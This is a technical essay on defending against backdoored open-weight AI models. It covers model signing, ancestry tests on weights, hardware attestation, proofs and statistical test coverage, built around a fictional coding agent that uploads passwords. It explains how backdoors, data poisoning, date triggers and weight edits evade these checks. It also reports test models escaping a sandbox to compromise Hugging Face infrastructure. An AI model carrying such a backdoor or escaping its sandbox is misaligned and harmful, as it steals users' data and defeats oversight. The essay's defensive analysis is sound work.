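NVIDIA has the most complete programme of those described here. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, just before publication. Signed models carry a badge, and users can download NVIDIA's public certificate to check the files. NVIDIA's example of the badge is on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, so the signature there identifies the file's publisher, not the company that first trained the model.

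A signature made only at publication would cover any changes made to the model after training ended. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could alter a model in that period, and recommends signing both at the end of training and at publication.

Google's Kaggle, another model hub, has experimented with automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the author uploads a model as usual and the hub signs it using the identity of the author's account. Signing this way is almost effortless, but a "signed" label would not indicate quality, because anyone who can upload a model would get one.

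Hugging Face uploaders can choose to sign a commit, which is a recorded change to a repository, with a key registered to their account. The site then shows a "Verified" badge. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the site controls who can change a repository, but someone making an unsigned change can put anyone's name on it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that outsiders had trouble checking these signatures themselves because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys at the time, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display.

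A publisher can also add an OMS signature to a model on Hugging Face without the site's help. IBM does this for all checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models, and in August 2026 its *Granite* page still advertised the family, then at version 4.2, as cryptographically signed. But IBM's *Signature verification* guide calls model signing an experimental feature. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its signing product list model signing as a technology preview, and the standard tool's listing described version 1.1.1 as alpha software. Signing a model is fairly easy, but most users can't yet insist on a signature without giving up a large share of the available models.

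### One backdoor, five routes

Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent from Alder, a fictional publisher. Alder signs its models through Sigstore and has told the company directly which identity it signs with. The company refuses any model without a valid signature from that identity. In each case below, the model the company receives has a backdoor that uploads the company's passwords.

| How the backdoor got there | Whose signature the model has | Result of the check |
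|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file in transit | Alder's, but for the original file | Fails |
| Someone uploaded a look-alike | The impostor's, or none | Fails |
| Someone stole Alder's account | Alder's, if the thief can sign as Alder | Passes if the thief can sign |
| Alder planted the backdoor | Alder's | Passes |
| Alder unknowingly trained on poisoned data | Alder's | Passes |

**If an attacker alters the file in transit,** its hash no longer matches the one in Alder's manifest. The attacker can write a new manifest but can't sign it as Alder. They could also delete the signature, which would fool a company that checks signatures only when they are present.

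The same check protects the company against an intruder at the hub, provided the company runs it on its own computers and obtained Alder's identity from somewhere other than the hub. An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace a model and display a reassuring badge beside it. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

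In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that installed password-stealing software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated the count.

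An impostor can sign such an upload with their own account, and the signature will be valid. The company in the example rejects the upload because it requires Alder's signature specifically. A user who looks only for a "signed" or "Verified" label might accept it. Users also can't require the real publisher's signature if that publisher doesn't sign its models.

**Stolen publisher account.** A thief who has only the password for Alder's hub account can upload a backdoored model but can't sign it as Alder, so the company rejects it. With the login that Alder uses for signing, the thief can obtain a certificate and produce a valid signature. Automatic signing of the kind Kaggle tried would make this worse, because the same account would both upload and sign.

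The thief's signature appears in the public log under Alder's name, so Alder can still detect the theft by noticing an entry it didn't make. Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log for this reason. But this works only if Alder is watching, and the company may already have installed the model by the time anyone warns it.

**Dishonest publisher.** Alder trains the backdoor into the model, hashes the files, signs the manifest and uploads everything. The company downloads exactly those files. The hashes match, the signature is Alder's and the log contains the right entry. Verification succeeds because every statement it tests is true: Alder did publish this model, and nobody has changed it since. Liu and Tsai make the same point about people who publish quantised copies, who can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as an honest one. (Such a person can also take an honest model from Alder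 and backdoor the copy, and Alder's signature on the original would do nothing to prevent it.)

A provenance record would make the attack slightly riskier for Alder. It would have to either leave the poisoned examples out of the record, a lie that someone might later expose, or include them and hope that nobody reads the data. Including them may not be very risky, because a reviewer could miss several hundred poisoned examples in a large dataset, especially if the data is private and the record gives only a hash.

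**Honest publisher with poisoned data.** An outsider slipped poisoned examples into data that Alder collected, and Alder recorded the dataset accurately and signed the model in good faith. Alder's computers could be secure and still train a backdoor into the model, because the problem is in the data. Google (2025) argued, when the signing tool reached version 1.0, that signing and checking a model at every stage guarantees that users can trust it, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That condition does not rule out poisoned data.

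### What signatures can do after an attack

The best argument for model signing is that signatures and provenance records make a bad model much easier to deal with once someone has found it. The argument is good, but each benefit depends on conditions that often don't hold today. People who work on signing don't generally present it as a way to detect backdoors.

One benefit of a signature is that it helps show who published a model. If researchers find a backdoor in a model that Alder signed, Alder can't plausibly say that someone altered the file after release. It would have to admit that it published the model or show that someone had stolen its signing identity. This gives an established company a strong reason to be careful, but it has less effect on someone who signs with a new email account, since the signature leads only to that account.

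The log can also expose a publisher who gives different models to different people, such as a clean one to a testing laboratory and a backdoored one to a chosen victim. The publisher could still sign both versions, so Google's claim that the log makes this impossible is too strong. But the log does make it easier to discover, because the two versions would have different hashes and both signatures would be in the log. A victim who compared hashes with the laboratory would see that it had tested a different model.

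Signatures also help with recalls. A warning that gives the exact hash lets organisations find the model on their computers and remove it. Without a reliable hash, they would have to search by name, and names are easy to copy or change. An admission gate could then block that hash and refuse other models from the same signer until investigators know more.

Provenance records are most helpful when the publisher was honest. If investigators trace Alder's backdoor to one dataset, they can look for other models whose records list that dataset and warn those models' users. Google hopes that machine-readable records could automate much of this work. Few uploaders currently declare their training data, so there would be little to search.

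A recall by hash also misses every modified version of the model. Fine-tuning, merging or quantising it produces new files with new hashes, and the backdoor may still be present in them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that existing records only partly connect a vulnerable model to its descendants and to the applications that use it. The researchers had to combine several data sources to trace these connections. They recommend a public system of vulnerability records for models, like the one for ordinary software, so that warnings can pass from a model to its descendants. Warnings can only reach descendants that have been identified, and when uploaders leave out the parent or give a false one, investigators have to look for evidence of descent in the weights.

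## Can a checkpoint's ancestry be tested from the model itself?

Someone who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether they share an ancestor. It is much harder to tell which came first, and neither answer shows whether a model contains a backdoor.

### Why test a claimed parent?

Suppose Alder says its coding agent is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B. Neither Hugging Face's unverified parent field nor a signature would confirm this. The claim could be false without any dishonesty, for example if a third party re-uploaded the model and entered the wrong parent.

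Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a model's ancestry matters for security because models can inherit weaknesses. In experiments they cite, adversarial prompts (text designed to make a model misbehave) developed on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. Some backdoor detectors also need the base model's weights for comparison, and a defender who used the wrong base would measure differences that Alder's fine-tuning did not cause.

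Similar behaviour is poor evidence of ancestry. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs, so the student resembles its teacher but inherits none of its weights. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) point out in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that models with different origins can also give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. The weights are better evidence because pretraining starts from random numbers and fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained weights only slightly. But a test of the weights will miss anything a student learned from its teacher's outputs, which can include harmful tool calls.

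### How one weight test works

The simplest test measures the cosine similarity between the weights at the same positions in two models. It is 1 if one set of weights is a scaled copy of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This works for ordinary fine-tunes, but it is easy to defeat. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them and adjust the next matrix to match, which moves the weights without changing the model's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on fine-tuned models from four public families, and cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

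Their own test avoids the problem. A language model consists of a series of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. In the part of the block that they use, one matrix, W_in, turns the input into hidden units and another, W_out, turns the hidden units into the correction. They multiply the two:

M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the hidden units rearranges both matrices, and the two changes cancel in the product. Rescaling the units cancels in the same way.

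M is still not a good fingerprint, because all models of this kind develop a similar pattern during training. The numbers on the diagonal of M add up to an unusually large total, positive or negative, which mathematicians call the trace. A test that used only this pattern was no better than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove it by subtracting the average diagonal entry from every diagonal entry:

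R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the trace, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), its trace is −4 and the average diagonal entry is −2, so R has the rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). Writing the entries of R as a single vector and scaling it to length 1 gives φ, the block's "centred residual signature".

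To compare models A and B, each with N blocks, they pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and take the average:

S(A, B) = (1/N) Σ φ_i(A) · φ_π(i)(B)

The sum runs over the blocks of A, and π(i) is the block of B paired with block i. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The verifier also scores A against several independently trained models of the same shape, and counts B as related if B's score is higher than all of theirs.

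### How accurate is it?

Thakur and Khoury trained eight small language models from scratch, each with about 30 million weights, and made altered copies of them. They reserved three of the eight for the final test, which gave these results:

| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, adapter merged in | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
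| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30% to 70% of weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled from the reference | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so any threshold between 0.004 and 0.855 would have classified all 45 pairs correctly. But the pairs came from only three reference models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent pairs would be.

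The test also worked on public models. Against LLaMA-2-7B, two fine-tuned descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had undergone lengthy further pretraining, scored only 0.336, but none of seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004. (The paper's text gives a lower maximum for these seven, but its table contradicts that figure.) The gap is convincing, but seven comparisons can't support a strong statistical claim, because the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 8 even if a suspect outscores all seven models.

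A merge of two different models is harder to test than an adapter merged into its base. In 40 comparisons on small networks that were not language models, the score rose steadily with the share of the merged network that came from the reference model, so the score can show partial descent.

The method only works on models with the same number of layers and the same width, and a low score doesn't prove independence. In one experiment on a small network, an attacker could make a copy look unrelated by adjusting its weights to lower the score, which increased its error by only 1.5%. This would help someone hide a stolen model, but it would be less useful to someone distributing a backdoor, who may well prefer to say truthfully that their model descends from a popular one.

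### Testing models on a public hub

The modelDNA tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model with seven billion weights, because downloading every model in full would make large-scale testing expensive. It samples weights at positions fixed by each matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from two models of the same shape come from matching positions. It combines four measures of similarity into a probability that the models are related. It reports a relation if the probability is at least 0.90 and gives no result if it is between 0.50 and 0.90.

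They tested the tool on public models whose publishers had documented the parent models. It identified the right parent for all 13 scored models and reported no relation in any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.660. They excluded two difficult cases from the scoring. The tool gave no verdict on a quantised copy in a format it can't fully read, and it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had added layers to an existing model.

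Zero errors in 107 pairs is a good result, but the true error rate could still plausibly be almost 3% even if the pairs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because the same models appeared in many of them. Small error rates also add up when a tool compares each suspect with many candidates. With a 1% chance of a false match on each of the 37 base models in the reference database, an unrelated model would have about a 31% chance of matching at least one.

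A more serious weakness for detecting backdoors is that the tool can mistake a fine-tune for a quantised copy. It correctly matched a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B to its original, with a similarity of 0.998. But it labelled Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of LLaMA-2, as a quantised copy because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. At four bits or fewer, rounding can change the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. If someone added a backdoor to a model and then quantised it, the tool might give it the same label as a model that had only been quantised.

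### What went into a merge?

The same samples can reveal the recipe for a merge. Since most merges are close to weighted averages, the samples average in the same way as the full weights. If y is the list of samples from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are those from the candidate parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where the shares α add up to 1. A standard fit of this equation fails because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base and so nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir get around this by subtracting one model, preferably the shared base, from all the others before fitting. That leaves the changes made by each parent's fine-tuning, which differ much more than the full weights do.

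Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated the shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but didn't classify the model as a merge. For that, it requires the combined parents to reduce the error of the fit by 30% compared with the best single parent, and here the reduction was only 22%. Adding an irrelevant second parent can reduce the error for an ordinary fine-tune by about 25%, so the 30% threshold avoids some false positives, but it also misses some real merges.

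An investigator could use this method to estimate how much of a known backdoored checkpoint went into a merge, but would have to list the candidates first. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, the fit gave a grandparent a share of 0.44. That share showed that the two models were related, but not how the model was made. The fit will also miss any backdoored checkpoint that isn't listed.

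### Which model came first?

The weight tests described so far detect shared ancestry but don't show which model is the parent. This matters for backdoor warnings because a child can inherit its parent's backdoor, but a backdoor added to the child doesn't affect the parent. Upload dates help, but a parent may have stayed private or been uploaded after its child under a new name.

Ogawa and colleagues look for direction in what each model has learned. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probability to the correct answers in its training examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep some of this gain. For each task, the researchers take the average log-probability per token that the suspected child gives to the correct answers and subtract the same figure for the suspected parent. Call the result the gain. A true parent and child should show a large gain on one task, the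 one used for the child's fine-tuning, and almost none on the others. The score for each possible parent is

s = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, |smallest gain|)

where the smallest gain is often negative. Suppose a base model was fine-tuned on mathematics, and the result was then fine-tuned on translation. From the mathematics model to the translation model, the gains might be 0 for mathematics and 0.8 for translation, which gives a score of 0.8. From the base model to the translation model they might be 0.6 and 0.8, for a score of 0.2. Reversing the true parent and child gives gains of 0 and −0.8 and a score of −0.8. An algorithm then chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

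In 25 experimental families of seven or nine models, this method identified 74.0% of parents when the researchers used the original training examples. With new examples of the same tasks, it identified 55.8%, compared with 50.7% for a method based on output similarity and 31.7% for naming the base model every time. For families built on the largest base model, it identified only 23.3% with new examples, which was worse than always naming the base.

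These are modest results under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the base model and every fine-tuning task, had every intermediate model, and excluded merges. They also tried to estimate which model was the base, and succeeded in 22 of 25 families with the training examples and 15 of 25 without them. An attacker won't disclose a malicious fine-tuning task, such as uploading passwords. But investigators of open-weight models can compare weights as well as probabilities. When the researchers compared the weights directly, they found every parent-child link in their trees, but did not determine which model was the parent.

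### Comparing what parent and child know

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights and behaviour. (Their "attestation" is a test of descent and involves no signed statement.) They build an artificial third model to represent what changed between parent and child:

evolution model = starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

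The starting weights are those from which the parent's training began. If the child came from the parent, the knowledge it kept, combined with the knowledge in the evolution model, should match the parent's. For language models, the researchers ask all three models 300 questions, collect five answers to each, and convert the answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network, trained on pairs with known relations, combines the child's list with the evolution model's and measures how closely the result matches the parent's.

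The test identified 97% of true relations in a Llama 3.1 family and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family, and wrongly linked 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs, respectively. An earlier method that used only the weights wrongly linked 33% and 21%. The new test could also usually distinguish a direct parent from a more distant relative. Given one true parent and one false one from the Llama 3 family, it would score the true parent higher about 98% of the time.

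The test's main disadvantage is that someone must first collect known model families, train the network and obtain suitable starting weights. That might be practical for a hub, but hardly for someone choosing a coding assistant. Distillation and heavy pruning weakened the test. In experiments with image classifiers, it recognised 76% of good distilled copies and 36% of poor ones. It still found some relations that comparing weights would miss.

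### The Pangu dispute

A false match can do damage. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only some of them at a time. Developers can make one by copying and rearranging the weights of an ordinary model, and HonestAGI said Huawei had done this while claiming to have trained from scratch.

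*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which control how a model relates different parts of a text. Plotting these measurements from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each type of matrix. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper went well beyond this finding, accusing Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and saying that Pangu's main contributors were probably aware of their misconduct.

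Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the analysis while the dispute was in the news.

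The correlation is real evidence, but it doesn't justify the accusations. Each curve has only one point per layer, and twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A correlation of 0.927 also does not mean a 92.7% chance of copying. Zhang and Goldstein report that the method was later 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. That is a good reason to investigate a match, but a benchmark average can't settle a dispute about one pair or show what the people involved knew.

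An accuser can also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a fingerprinting method that computes its result from a model's weights and some chosen input text. The attackers raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable text. Fixing the text in advance would prevent this attack, and Thakur and Khoury's test uses no text. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, recommends supporting evidence and a way to contest the result before anyone acts on an attribution with serious consequences.

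The same caution applies to backdoors. If investigators wrongly link a model to a poisoned checkpoint, organisations may remove the model and stop trusting its publisher. The publisher would find it hard to recover without an established way to prove the model clean.

### True ancestry, harmful model

Ancestry tests can help investigators find the descendants of a known backdoored checkpoint, which they can then check for the same trigger. A defender can also use ancestry tests to confirm the base model before examining what the fine-tuning changed.

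Confirming a model's parent doesn't show that the fine-tuning was harmless. The backdoored model in *SilentCall* and its matched clean model were both fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B with LoRA. Both would probably score close to 1 against Qwen3-8B, since the small models that Thakur and Khoury altered with LoRA all scored at least 0.996. If Alder published the backdoored model and named Qwen3-8B as its parent, the test would confirm that claim even though the model steals passwords.

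The parent itself may be poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a base model's backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, so a checkpoint could contain a backdoor even if an honest developer named its parent accurately and a perfect ancestry test confirmed it.

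## Can training and test results be bound to a checkpoint?

Special hardware can bind training and test results to a checkpoint. A processor can sign evidence of which program trained or tested the checkpoint and what result it produced. The publisher then can't invent a test score or leave poisoned examples out of a training record, but the tests are no better at finding a trigger.

Suppose Alder reports that its coding agent made no harmful tool calls in 10,000 tests. Because the weights are open, anyone with the same tests and a suitable computer could check this, but most users won't, and the tests may be private. A claim about training is harder to check, since training again on the same data usually gives slightly different weights.

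### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never has, and detects tampering. Early TEEs protected a single program, but newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is large enough to hold a language model.

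Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what ran inside. A test of Alder's model would go like this:

1. The machine starts a TEE from a published software image, and the hardware records a hash of that image.
2. The software loads the checkpoint, the test program and the test questions, and hashes each of them.
3. It runs the tests and hashes the result.
4. The hardware signs all of these hashes with a key that the operator can't extract. The signed data also includes a number chosen by whoever requested the test, so that nobody can present an old result as a new one.
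5. A verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's public key. They then compare the software's hash with that of the published image, and the checkpoint's hash with that of their own download.

An ordinary signature on a test score proves only that Alder reported the score. Here, if Alder altered the test program to print a perfect score, the program's hash would change and the verifier would notice.

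### Attesting a test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. Each first checks that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is running the expected software. The provider then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the tests and publishes one overall result in a public log, with hashes of the model, program and questions. Users can later query the model in another TEE, and each answer comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

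Open weights need no secrecy, but private questions are still useful because Alder can't train its model to pass them.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It had to use an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. The TEE therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the unprotected cores. At those speeds, 10,000 agent tests of 1,000 tokens each would take about two months in the TEE and 14 hours on the GPU.

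Limited memory also forced the researchers to test a 4-bit copy of the model. It answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. The system can attest that the copy came from the original, so a provider could test the copy and deploy the original. The copy's results may be a reasonable approximation of the original's general knowledge. Relying on them is riskier for backdoors, because the two are different checkpoints and a trigger might work in only one of them.

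### Attesting training as well

Newer hardware removes much of the cost. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built *PAL\*M* on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU with its own TEE and attestation. Their system can attest several kinds of job, and they measured these costs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Job | What the signed evidence connects | Extra time, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
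| Fine-tuning | Base model, dataset and settings to the new model | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Quantisation | Original model and settings to the copy | 4.8% |
| Evaluation on MMLU | Model and test questions to the score | 2.5% to 11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | Model and conversation to the reply | 11.4% |

The higher figures for fine-tuning and evaluation are for datasets that stay on disk. All the figures exclude the overhead of the TEE, because the comparison runs also used one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a noticeable delay for users and a steady loss of throughput, but concludes that running models in a TEE on one H100 is practical. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a TEE can cover a model too large for one GPU.

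Large datasets create a problem, because they stay on a disk that the operator controls. If the software hashed the whole dataset at the start, the operator could swap some records before training read them. *PAL\*M* instead hashes each record at the moment of reading. Training reads the records in random order, so the system needs a combined hash that doesn't depend on order, and multiplication provides one:

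H = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n) mod P

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and P is a fixed prime. Hashing the position with the record makes substitutions detectable. If the operator supplies record 7 in place of record 3, the software hashes the text of record 7 with the number 3, and H no longer matches the expected value.

Attestations can also be chained. One can show that Alder fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a certain dataset, and another that someone quantised the result. If the hashes match at each step and the last one matches the user's file, nobody could have added another round of training in between. This would help against a redistributor who backdoors a model before quantising it, a change that modelDNA might miss.

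### Who has to be trusted?

A verifier still has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the software in the published image. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a protocol-checking program, to confirm that an operator who controls the rest of the machine can't forge the evidence. Their analysis assumes the hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

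The exclusion of physical attacks matters because they can be used to fake attestation. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to make unprotected GPU work pass as protected. Intel (2025) replied that such attacks remained outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix.

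If Alder tests its own model on servers in its own building, it has the access this attack needs. Its evidence would be more convincing if the job ran at a cloud company with no stake in the result. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the job on hardware from different makers, so that a verifier can choose which maker to trust.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip maker. For training, such a proof could show that a known procedure produced the published checkpoint from a given base model and dataset, while keeping the dataset private.

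Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the field by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The fine-tuning in *SilentCall* took about 400 steps, so proving the whole run at this rate would take between 14 and 28 hours, or longer if each step processed more text than the measured ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds a step and that a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Proofs are therefore becoming practical for small fine-tuning runs, but they are still impractical for the pretraining of a large model.

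Proving a test result takes less computation than proving the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model. The basic score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, so an auditor could use it to find a hidden upload only if they already knew roughly what the trigger and the upload looked like.

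### The chance of missing a trigger

A behavioural attestation is a signed or hardware-backed record of how one checkpoint behaved in specified tests. Suppose the hardware, software and signature are all sound, and the record shows that Alder's agent made no harmful call in 10,000 tests.

Let q be the chance that a single test happens to contain the trigger, and assume that the payload always follows and that the tester always recognises it. One test misses the backdoor with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n tests miss it is

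(1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 (q = 0.0001), the probability that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that to 5% would take about 30,000 tests.

An unreliable backdoor is harder to find. If the payload appears in only a fraction *a* of triggered tests, *q* becomes *qa* in the formula. In *Kerkoporta*, attack success on unfamiliar code was as low as 33%. At that rate, 10,000 tests would miss the same trigger about 72% of the time. Similar tests also provide less evidence than independent ones, so 10,000 rewordings of one request might be equivalent to only a few independent tests.

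The same formula gives the most that a clean result can prove. To find the highest rate of harmful calls, r, that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, statisticians set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, this gives r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Pallakonda and colleagues apply it to their matched clean model, which never attempted the upload in 12,000 trials, and get an upper bound of 0.025%. For Alder's 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%. An agent that handles a million requests a day could attack 300 times a day without exceeding that bound.

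The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the tests. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe. If the tests never contain the attacker's trigger, q is zero and (1 − q)ⁿ is 1 for every n, so more tests of the same kind don't help. This happens when the trigger is a date next year and the tests don't change the system date. If each test in *SilentCall* had used either 2026 or an earlier year with equal probability, ten tests would have missed the backdoor only about one time in a thousand. Varying the right condition helps far more than adding tests, but the tester has to think of that condition first.

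A tester can still find a backdoor by accident. Five of the six models in *SilentCall* sometimes attempted the upload without the trigger. At a false trigger rate of 0.3%, 10,000 similar tests with the wrong date would produce about 30 attempts, which the tester would see only by looking at the tool calls. The sixth model made no attempts in 1,000 requests, so testers can't rely on false triggers.

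Readers of an attestation therefore need to know what the tests varied, such as dates, tools, system prompts and file names. Keeping the questions private prevents Alder from training around them, but then users can't check whether the tests ever changed the date. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions beforehand. If the regulator knew what to look for, it could check the coverage on the public's behalf.

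### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the backdoor

Many published evaluations consist of benchmark scores, so a developer might reasonably start by attesting those. Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether safety and factuality benchmarks could reveal their backdoor. They compared the backdoored models with matched clean models on four of them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 8B: clean | 8B: backdoored | 4B: clean | 4B: backdoored |
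|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 55.3 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 92.3 | 84.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| XSTest | Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 84.0 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 35.4 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 25.5 |

(The backdoored models shown here had only ordinary fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning.)

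The scores don't separate the backdoored models from the clean ones. The larger backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one on TruthfulQA, and both sizes did better on XSTest, though a damaged model should do worse. The only large gap is 7.7 points on BBQ, and it shrinks to 1.6 points in the smaller model. There was only one clean model of each size, so this gap could be due to either the poison or chance. Ordinary fine-tuning without any poisoned examples caused a larger change, lowering the larger model's TruthfulQA score from 67.0 to 55.3. A tester who compared a suspect model only with its base model could therefore easily mistake a harmless change for a backdoor.

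The benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor because they average over ordinary requests, on which the backdoored model behaves almost exactly like the clean one. Even if one question in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model got it wrong, its score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Capability benchmarks did not reveal it either. The larger backdoored models lost 6 to 8 points on GTA, a tool-use benchmark, but the clean model lost about as much.

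If Alder had run these benchmarks on the backdoored model inside a TEE, the signature would be valid and the scores correct, but the model would still steal passwords. Since a TEE can run any test program, an auditor could attest something more useful, such as a count of unexpected tool calls across many dates and sets of tools. The single overall result in *Attestable Audits* would need to include that count, because an average could hide the unexpected calls. Pallakonda and colleagues propose tests that vary everything a real deployment might vary and test more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to change, but nobody yet knows how to build such a test well.

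### Can attested training data fill the gap?

An auditor who can't guess the trigger might look for it in the training data. Unlike an ordinary provenance record, an attestation of the kind in *PAL\*M* can't omit the poisoned examples, because the TEE hashes the records used in training. If Alder publishes a dataset and the hashes match, readers know that it is the one used in training.

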